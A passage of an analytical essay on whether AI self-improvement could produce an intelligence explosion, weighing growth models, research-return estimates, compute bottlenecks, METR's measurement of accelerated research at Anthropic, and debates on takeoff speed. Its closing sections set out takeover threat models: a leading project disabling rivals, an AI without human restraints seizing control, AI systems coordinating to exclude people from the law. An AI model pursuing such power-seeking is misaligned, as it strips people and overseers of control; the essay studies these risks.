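| About 1 billion-fold | 6.5 years | 15 years | more than 500 years |

Eth and Davidson calculate that with returns of 0.7 each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, while the table assumes 20%. Their calculation leaves out duplicated effort, which is equivalent to setting *λ* at 1. Duplication brings growth closer to exponential whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. When progress is speeding up, a larger workforce adds less to it, and when progress is slowing down, a workforce that grows too slowly holds it back less.

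A fizzle can still be very fast for a while. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes one month. With returns of 0.7, on their calculation, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, perhaps comparable to the yearly progress of the best AI systems in 2025 from all sources together. They expect a quick start because training a system takes far more compute than running one copy. A company that had just finished training its automated researcher could therefore use the same chips to run a huge number of copies, possibly equal to millions of excellent human researchers.

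That jump in the workforce happens once, and it doesn't depend on claim 2. Someone who thinks each later doubling will take longer than the last can still expect an alarming first year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that a constant tenfold speedup would fit a decade of ordinary progress into every year.

### Estimates of the returns

In principle, the returns to research are simple to estimate. They equal the time research effort takes to double divided by the time software efficiency takes to double. If effort doubles every twelve months and efficiency every nine, the returns are about 1.3.

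Researchers measure efficiency by picking a fixed level of performance and tracking how much compute a system needs to reach it. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to fourteen months. Research effort is harder to measure. For image recognition, Epoch AI estimated it by counting the different authors who had published on the subject using modern methods.

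Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's central estimates, which were 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing systems need, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard kind of logic puzzle. They add a figure of about 4 for algorithms in general, which they get by comparing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of roughly 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. They tell readers to take this figure "with an especially large grain of salt".

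They consider image recognition the most relevant of these fields to advanced AI. But its estimate ranges from below 1 to above 1, and counting authors doesn't capture changes in their ability or effort. The estimate also concerns the cost of training a system, whereas the workforce in the growth equation depends on the cost of running one. This difference may not matter much, since OpenAI found that the two costs fell at almost the same pace in image recognition.

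Eth and Davidson note that the estimates leave out improvements developers add after the main training and don't fully count new abilities. Correcting each omission could plausibly double the estimated returns, so they raise their best guess to between 1 and 4. But researchers had more compute every year throughout the period studied, and the extra compute may have caused some of the gains. For a fixed stock of chips, they therefore lower the guess to between 0.5 and 2. They put the chance of a software-only explosion at 30% to 60% if the first systems able to automate AI research arrive, the hardware then stays fixed and people do not step in to prevent it.

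These estimates make claim 2 a serious possibility, which is more than Good or Chalmers could show, but they don't establish it. The threshold of 1 lies well inside the final range, and the adjustments, which are matters of judgement, are large enough to change the result from an explosion to a fizzle or the reverse.

The estimates also describe human researchers, and a workforce of AI systems could have a different *λ*. Eth and Davidson expect less duplicated effort, because copies of a system can share what they know in ways that people cannot. Salvaggio's worry about teams of near-identical agents suggests more duplication, because copies of one model may all try the same thing. If *λ* fell from 0.6 to 0.45 for this reason while *β* stayed at 0.5, the accelerating case in the table would become a fizzle.

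### How long each trip round the loop takes

The growth equation treats feedback as continuous, as if every small improvement took effect immediately, but someone has to build and test the improved system first. The *generation time* is how long it takes to get from one AI system to its improved successor.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave a neat example of its importance in 1985. Computing speed was doubling about every two years. Suppose that AI systems take over the work of keeping this up. After two years computers are twice as fast, so the artificial researchers think twice as fast and produce the next doubling in one year. The one after takes half a year, then a quarter:

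2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

In Solomonoff's argument, an infinite number of doublings fits into four years. The argument assumes that the researchers face no diminishing returns, since each doubling takes them the same amount of thinking, and that they never have to wait for a factory.

The sum of the intervals is finite because they shrink so quickly. If no trip round the loop could take less than a month, at most twelve would fit into a year. Each would add a finite amount to what the systems can do, so the total on any given date would be finite too, however large each addition was.

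Even if the intervals shrink towards zero, there may still not be a vertical asymptote. If the trips take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows slowly but without limit, so again only a finite number of trips happen before any given date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that, when improvement comes in separate steps, there is a vertical asymptote only if the trip times add up to a finite total and ability grows without bound. The gains per trip can be tiny, and can even shrink, as long as they add up to infinity. But if the trips don't shorten fast enough, there is no asymptote, however large the gains are.

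Growth can still be faster than exponential with a fixed generation time, as long as each generation multiplies ability by more than the last one did. If a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continued in this way, its growth would keep accelerating, but it would never become infinite on any particular date. The 7.5 years in the worked case therefore come from treating the feedback as continuous and should not be read as a forecast, and few people, if any, expect a real system to reach infinity.

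The more practical question is how short the generations can get. Some loops, such as rewriting the software through which a model uses its tools, take seconds. Training a large model takes months, and developing a new kind of chip-making machine can take decades. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that the fastest loops improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so these loops would probably run out of improvements soon if nothing else changed.

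Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the training runs. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the run before, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. But a developer who uses better algorithms to finish training sooner has less of the gain left for making the next system more capable. Eth and Davidson conclude that the need to retrain would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

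The two views are closer than they look. In the accelerating case in the table, each doubling takes at least two months for about the first five years, by which time efficiency has risen roughly 65,000-fold. A minimum generation time of two months would therefore rule out the asymptote but still allow a great deal of acceleration first. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a similar course as plausible, in which growth accelerates while automation shortens the generations, becomes a fast but steady exponential when they can get no shorter, and finally levels off. Claim 2 would then be true for a limited time.

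### Thorstad's objection

The best-developed philosophical criticism concerns how long each improvement would keep speeding up the next. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but he rejects the assumption that their intelligence would then grow at an accelerating rate through many orders of magnitude. In his view, defenders of the hypothesis have assumed this sustained growth without showing it.

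Accelerating growth often stops. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A model published in 1960 extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Thorstad makes the same complaint about Chalmers's example of Turing. The example is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Even if a small difference in ability had large effects then, that is little evidence about the fiftieth generation of self-improving machines. He adds that the example confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they could not have done the same work. Both criticisms seem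 right, so the example gives the proportionality thesis very little support.

Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* meets a similar objection. In it, intelligence improves at a rate equal to the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making the next improvement. To get a vertical asymptote, Bostrom supposes that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve. His evidence is largely Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he combines with progress in software and treats as the result of roughly constant effort. But economists have found that a doubling took eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Treating the effort as roughly constant looks like a plain mistake, and correcting it removes the main historical evidence for falling difficulty.

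Thorstad takes the same figure as evidence that ideas generally become harder to find as a field matures, because the easier ones are found first. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He argues that replacing the human researchers with machines would not help, because the difficulty lies in the ideas that remain, not in the researchers.

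The growth equation already allows for this. A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find, and progress still accelerates if *λ* is larger. Thorstad acknowledges that some defenders build diminishing returns into their models, but he answers that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of improvement. That is true, but in an automated field the workforce compounds too, so the result depends on whether the workforce grows faster than research productivity falls.

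Thorstad's examples of falling research productivity cannot settle claim 2, because productivity can fall steeply while returns stay far above 1. His own example of Moore's law shows this. Between 1971 and 2014, doubling every two years produced about 21 doublings, while research effort rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. Chips therefore improved by about five doublings for each doubling of research effort. Davidson's separate estimates of the returns to hardware research are about as high, at roughly 7 overall and 5 for the chips used in AI. These may be too high, because some of the gains counted as returns to research came from larger factories and more experienced workers. High returns don't mean that hardware would explode, because better chips also require factories and enormous amounts of money.

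Chalmers had already replied to the complaint about sustained growth. The proportionality thesis has to hold only for some type of system that people can build, and only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence, perhaps fewer than a hundred. This is much easier to believe than a claim about unlimited growth. But it still takes a reason to think the thesis holds for those steps, and the example of Turing doesn't provide one.

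Another disagreement is about how to measure improvement. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvement at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. If intelligence behaves the same way, exponential growth in intelligence would need inputs that grow even faster. But the linear trend in chess partly reflects the rating scale, which is logarithmic, so each extra hundred points multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by the same factor. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes, someone could equally well report the same record as exponential growth in the odds of winning.

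The growth equation avoids this problem by measuring efficiency, which has a natural unit in the compute saved. But its conclusion is therefore also about efficiency. It describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and a company could have practically unlimited labour from systems that all share the same blind spot. Chalmers noted the general difficulty in 2010. An explosion requires only one ability that improves itself, such as programming, but people care about it because of other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, and it is an open question how closely those would follow. Thorstad argues against the prediction of a machine as far beyond people as people are beyond mice, and the equation could be right about efficiency even if no such machine ever appears.

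Thorstad's view of what the evidence can show has support from people who take an explosion much more seriously than he does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically: without strong assumptions about the form of the growth curve, no measurement over a limited period can confirm or rule out that a process will reach a singularity. Returns above 1 today are only limited evidence for an explosion. The same limit applies to sceptics who measure returns below 1 or infer from the history of drugs and crops that AI research must slow down.

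Thorstad's low confidence in an explosion therefore rests heavily on his premise that growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders must supply the evidence. That seems fair for growth through many orders of magnitude, but less obviously so for the ten or so doublings that would make AI labour a thousand times more plentiful, since software efficiency has already doubled more times than that.

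Measurements taken early in the process might not help much in telling acceleration from a fizzle. In the worked cases, the accelerating version completes its first two doublings in 11.6 months and the fizzle completes them in 13.2. The difference is about seven weeks, while the estimate for language models put a single doubling anywhere from five to fourteen months.

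## What could stop the process, and what has been measured so far

Any intelligence explosion would eventually stop, because nothing physical grows forever. Claim 3 is that it would stop far above human level. Someone can accept that AI will take over AI research and that the feedback will speed up progress for a while, but still expect the process to run short of something that extra AI researchers cannot quickly supply. That might be compute for experiments, time to train new systems, skills that AI lacks, data, chips or electricity.

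### Compute for experiments

Testing research ideas takes a great deal of compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and 10% on final training runs. If AI systems did the work of a million extra researchers but the compute for experiments stayed the same, most of those systems might spend their time waiting for compute.

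How far extra labour can make up for scarce compute depends on what economists call the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ (sigma). When σ is high, a company can replace one input with more of the other, as a household can heat its rooms with gas or electricity. When σ is zero, each input is useless without the other, like left and right shoes. If labour (*L*) and compute for experiments (*K*) start out equally important, a standard formula is

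research effort = [½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Suppose AI multiplies the labour by 100 while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 1, where the formula becomes the square root of *KL*, it rises tenfold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour could more than double it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a software-only explosion. If σ is above 1, scarce compute does not prevent one, and the outcome depends on the returns to research. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get *easier* to find as research advances. In that case a fixed number of human researchers could cause one without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, extra labour still helps but counts for less. With equal weights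 on labour and compute, returns of 1.2 would shrink to 0.6, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating.

Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from what AI companies buy. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if compute is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have used far more of it per employee. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which would mean that limited compute does little to slow the process.

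The second model counts experiments close to the size of the company's largest systems instead of raw compute. Calculations have become cheaper, but the largest systems have grown so fast that each of these experiments costs more than before. This model gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which is the value in the shoes example.

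The data don't show which model is right, and neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute. This fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold, when they calculated compute prices differently, although they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried.

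People who expect an explosion reply that better researchers need fewer large experiments. If a researcher can learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, a fixed ability to learn from smaller experiments doesn't remove the bottleneck, because the small experiments grow along with the large systems. AI researchers would have to keep improving that ability.

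### Training time and work that AI does badly

Eth and Davidson expected that having to train each successor would delay an explosion but not prevent it. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) calculates how much the delay matters, using a reproduction number similar to Yudkowsky's *k*. This number compares how much an improvement in AI raises research productivity with how much harder the next improvement becomes. Gains grow from round to round only if the number is above 1. If it is 2 and a development cycle takes six months, an extra gain can at most quadruple in a year, however much the company spends on research.

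Work that AI cannot improve is a more serious obstacle. Suppose building a system involves two steps that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI makes that step a thousand times more efficient, the other still uses as much compute as before, so overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a "growth spurt".

A spurt can also end because little room for improvement remains. If a program already gets half the theoretical maximum out of its chips, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but picks only the low-hanging fruit. Anthropic's 52-fold speedup of a training program may have come partly from such easy improvements. A more capable model might find harder ones, and AI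 might start to improve the step that had been the bottleneck.

The acceleration could also continue but stay narrow. Chalmers noted that an explosion needs only one ability that improves itself, and Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that progress would be fast in work that computers can check but slow in messier fields. Claim 3 would then hold for AI research but not for intelligence in the broad sense. They add that a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly broaden the progress.

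### Data, chips and ceilings

Some of the progress that researchers credit to better algorithms may come from better data. If so, a million automated researchers would still need new examples to train models on, and for many skills these come from the world outside the company, at the speed things happen there. Cunningham and colleagues cite conflicting evidence. One researcher argues that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, while a study found that most of it lets developers get more out of the data they already have. Better filtering of existing text seems to be a one-time gain. AI systems could perhaps design exercises for training later systems, though people are only beginning to learn how to do this well.

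Better algorithms may also bring their full benefit only in larger systems. Cunningham and colleagues report one estimate that algorithms for the main phase of training improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest systems but only 1.5-fold for small ones. As an extreme case, suppose that capability equals training compute multiplied by algorithm quality, but that quality above the level of the compute brings no benefit. With compute fixed at 10, raising quality from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but further improvements in quality add nothing until compute increases.

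The reply is that capable AI earns money, which can buy more chips. This second feedback loop is already running, with worldwide computing capacity growing about 3.3-fold a year. But it depends on factories, power stations, investors and politics. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

There may also be an ultimate ceiling, but it would defeat claim 3 only if it were low. Burtsev simulates progress towards a fixed limit, with human-level AI halfway there and superintelligence at 80%. AI takes 72 years to get from one to the other without feedback, but less than six months with strong feedback, in which case the acceleration fades only near the limit. Burtsev chose these positions for illustration, so the simulation isn't evidence that the real limit leaves so much room above human level. It does show that growth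 that is certain to level off can still reach superintelligence first. A new kind of AI system could also move the limit.

Two people who coauthored *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* reviewed most of these obstacles in a July note published by METR (2026). They did not find the evidence for any obstacle overwhelming, and could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

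### How strong the feedback is

Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate of whether AI progress can already accelerate without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Their condition is

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The index rises 6.5 points when efficiency increases about 2.7-fold. The calculation sets the returns to research at 1, because efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. The condition then holds if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

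Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Even a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is only about 9% per point, so the feedback seems too weak to sustain acceleration by itself.

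The margin is thin, though, because published estimates of how fast efficiency grows range from threefold to tenfold a year. Tenfold growth would raise the returns to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. If research effort has recently grown faster than threefold, the threshold rises. The 9% is also an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues expect each point to add more now than it used to.

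### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their effort was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time. They interviewed around fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

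METR's main figure uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, so the choice of method matters at least as much as the statistical error. METR concluded that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

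When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the combined trend a poor guide to Anthropic's progress.

METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

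That last finding bears directly on claim 3, but outsiders can't check it. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR quotes the company as saying the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have ended the argument.

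*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) disputes METR's 80%. If AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy them more compute for experiments, and this compute produces part of the gain. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow in the same proportion, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, and 55% of 80% is 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half. The extra compute might still be an indirect effect of AI, since AI made it worth buying. But if the acceleration depends on ever more chips, it will slow when growth in the chip supply slows.

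Under Anthropic's safety policy, acceleration is "dramatic" if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version the company gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the threshold.

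### From double speed to an explosion

An intelligence explosion requires more than a single doubling in the pace of research. The systems built at the doubled pace have to make research faster again, and their successors have to do the same. If the pace just stays doubled, each ten years' worth of progress takes five years.

Ajeya Cotra of METR explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that even keeping the doubled pace takes more and more help from AI. Cotra works backwards from METR's result, but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. For example, if software supplied half of the earlier growth, it would have to improve three times as fast. Cotra estimates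 two to three times, allowing for other causes of some of the speedup.

Software progress in turn depends on labour and on compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, the speedup in labour has to be the square of the speedup in software, so making software progress two to three times faster requires a labour speedup of four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required speedup may rise to perhaps ten times. Cotra compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

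Cotra then supposes that the speedup keeps growing as the models improve. More capable models make researchers faster, and faster researchers produce more capable models sooner. The naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year of November 2026.

For that to happen, each new model has to add more to research productivity than the harder problems take away, the gains have to carry over into the next model, and compute for experiments must not become the limit. Cotra's square corresponds to a σ of 1, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If σ were 0.5, with labour and compute equally important at the start, extra labour alone could never triple the speed of software research. So either experiments depend less on compute than that, or Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than 1.9, or, as Tadepalli argues, extra compute contributed to it.

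The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker support than it seems, because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In one of METR's *Notes*, from July, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its staff merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. Under standard economic assumptions, he infers only that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive. Cotra's figure is for later models and includes more than coding, but the gap between the two estimates is large. The extrapolation seems best read as a description of what happens if nothing slows or stops the process.

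Still, METR's result was higher than expected, which gives claim 3 some support. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, whose model Tadepalli borrows, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### Telling a one-off gain from an explosion

The table starts from the doubled pace and shows three ways progress could continue. Each step is two years' worth of progress at the old pace. The numbers are the months each step takes, and are illustrations rather than forecasts.

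| Pattern | First step | Second step | Third step | Fourth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off speed-up: the pace stays doubled | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Steady acceleration: the pace rises by the same amount each year | 12 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Explosion: the pace doubles after every step | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

All three patterns look the same after twelve months, and METR had about a year of data. If the first step ended in October 2026, the second would end in April 2027 under an explosion, in June under steady acceleration and in October under a one-off speed-up. Real scores are noisy enough to hide differences of a few months, so it could take until the third or fourth step to be sure which pattern is occurring.

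Public releases are even harder to interpret. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit that pattern, and including the latest of them raised the estimated speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

One-off gains often have an identifiable cause whose effect fades. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* notes that time horizons had begun to grow about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes the change to companies moving compute into reinforcement learning, and predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once this training makes up a sizeable part of their spending. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months is still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown has not arrived, but growth on this measure has not accelerated further either.

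Burtsev argues that researchers can't identify an explosion from the slope of a benchmark alone. A company with enough money and staff can make fast progress while its reproduction number is below 1, and a company just above 1 may look ordinary for some time. Researchers need to know how much each improvement in AI raises the productivity of the next round of research, and whether that effect is growing. On Cunningham and colleagues' rough threshold, for instance, a rise in the true speedup from fourfold to twelvefold would point to self-sustaining acceleration only if the models had gained fewer than eight index points in between.

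Measuring one company may not be enough, because companies learn from one another. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, and each gains 0.4 more from the other's improvements. Their combined reproduction number is 1.1, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone.

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to collect. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be rough, but these managers have relevant experience because they decide every week which experiments get compute.

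## Whether the most capable AI systems would control the future

Claim 4 is that AI systems that do research better than any person will shape what happens to the world. Research ability doesn't automatically give a system power. The system runs on a company's machines, in a country with courts and an army, and people can refuse its requests or cut off its electricity. Such systems could still come to shape the world in several ways, and in some of them the systems' own values matter much less than the short argument assumes.

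### From a small lead to a decisive one

Bostrom gave the best-known account in *Superintelligence*. He defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for complete world domination. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a post for an online reading group, summarises the reasoning. A project gains this advantage if it gets far enough ahead of its rivals. A faster *takeoff*, an AI's rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it, widens the gap. The leading project could then form a *singleton*, a single body able to make decisions for the whole world.

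Takeoff speed matters because serious rivals are often close behind the leader. In Bostrom's examples of Cold War technology races, the gaps ranged from about one month, for launching a person into space, to five years, for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. A takeoff lasting days would be over before a rival one month behind had begun its own. If it lasted decades, many projects would go through it at the same time. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could have either result.

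Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months until the AI does most of the work of improving itself and three more until it reaches superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead finishes in month 12, but its rival's AI doesn't take over most of that work until month 15. For the three months in between, one side has a superintelligence while the other still relies mainly on human researchers. Bostrom suggested that the leader could use this time to disable the rival's project and make its lead permanent.

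The leader would also have to want to take control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and may have had a decisive military advantage, but it didn't use the bomb to take over the world. Bostrom argued that an AI might lack the restraints people have, such as moral rules, aversion to risk and doubt about whether a plan will work. That depends on what the AI wants, so this version of claim 4 relies on part of claim 5.

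### What a six-month lead is worth

How much a head start grows depends on when the follower's research also speeds up. Suppose one developer is six months ahead of another at today's pace. If AI speeds up both developers' research on the same day, perhaps because they buy the same research tools, the gap stays at six months' worth of today's progress. The follower reaches the position the leader held that day sooner, in three months at twice today's pace and in about 18 days at ten times today's pace.

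But if each developer has to build its own automated researcher, a follower that is six months behind speeds up six months after the leader. In those six months, the leader, moving at ten times today's pace, makes sixty months' worth of progress, while the follower makes six. The gap therefore grows from six months' worth of progress to sixty, and it stays that size once both are moving at the new pace.

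The table gives the gaps in terms of progress at today's pace. The last column assumes that software efficiency currently triples every year and that both developers have the same number of chips.

| Pace after the speed-up | Gap if both speed up on the same day | Gap if the follower speeds up six months later | Leader's efficiency advantage with the later start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 6 months | 6 months | 1.7-fold |
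| Twice today's pace | 6 months | 12 months | 3-fold |
| Ten times today's pace | 6 months | 5 years | 243-fold |

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that self-improvement widens the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. The middle column shows when the gap does not widen. A threefold advantage is also much less threatening than a 243-fold one, since a rival could cancel it by using three times as many chips.

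It is unclear whether even a 243-fold advantage would be decisive. In a guest contribution to KatjaGrace's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because their owners gain more by selling them than by hoarding them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a company with a hundred times that budget would need only a hundredfold rise, so the estimate becomes less reassuring as AI companies grow. However, 243 times as much AI labour would not produce 243 times as much steel or electricity.

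A reader of the post, diegocaleiro, objected that a project could win without outproducing everyone, for example by stealing what others make. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to production than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to let it steal theirs. Another reader cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men defeated states of millions. Others pointed out that the Spaniards had brought diseases and gained many local allies. The example is still relevant because an AI could have human allies too, and might advise one side in a war and be in charge by the end of it.

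### Whether governments could react in time

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the technology and politics of the last century are compressed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, the American side would probably have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

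In the thought experiment, technology speeds up but people still think, negotiate and hold elections at the old speed. If people sped up too, the same events would just happen sooner. The thought experiment therefore has a second version, in which technology keeps its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

Governments would also have to know what was happening. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "adaptation lag" for safety measures and governance falling behind AI's abilities. At the time, the American and British government institutes that test AI models tested them only before release and had no way to track systems that companies used internally. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic gave outsiders some access to such systems, but METR has no power to intervene.

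Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the necessary safety practices take more than two years to prepare. At ten times today's pace, AI would advance as much in those two years as it otherwise would in twenty. They recommend that companies quickly tell their governments about dangerous new AI abilities, and that governments consider new legal powers to intervene.

Slow institutions make claim 4 more plausible but don't prove it. A government too slow to write good rules for a new technology may still be able to seize a data centre or turn off its power. A frightened government could do either before the system had any means to resist.

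### Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on a blog whether a single AI could improve so quickly that it took over the world, which they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Hanson expected a gradual change, more like the agricultural or industrial revolution. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this kind of change as many people inventing technologies that each make the next ones possible.

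Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who led one of the most forward-looking computer teams of the 1960s. Engelbart wanted his team to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, along with early forms of video conferencing and the web. The team seemed an ideal candidate for runaway improvement, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that effective tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community.

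Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools, unlike a self-improving AI, had left the minds doing the designing unchanged. He also expected AI systems to have trouble sharing what they learned, because each would store its knowledge in a form the others couldn't read. He therefore expected a system that got ahead to keep its lead. Hanson expected commercial developers to adopt common standards, and lone projects to lose to groups that shared their improvements.

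The AI industry so far looks more like Hanson's picture. Several companies compete and train their systems by broadly similar methods. Anthropic's redactions in METR's assessment suggest that useful ideas can still spread between companies, and that a leading company can try to prevent this. None of this shows what would happen once AI systems did all the research, the stage Yudkowsky was most concerned about.

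Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether people would be safe if no single system took control. Hanson thought that AI systems would respect human property, because taking it would endanger the laws that kept peace among the systems themselves. He expected people who no longer did useful work to own only a tiny share of future wealth, but thought that would be plenty to live on. Yudkowsky feared that the systems could easily coordinate to exclude people from the legal order. Laws that protect powerful parties from one another don't have to protect anyone else, so Hanson's safeguard seems rather weak.

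Even if Hanson is right on every point, people do not stay in charge. He expected competition to keep changing values, as it had in the past, and did not find this terrible. His view rejects only the short argument's claim that a single system's goals would decide everything. If he is right, giving one company's AI good values would influence one competitor among many.

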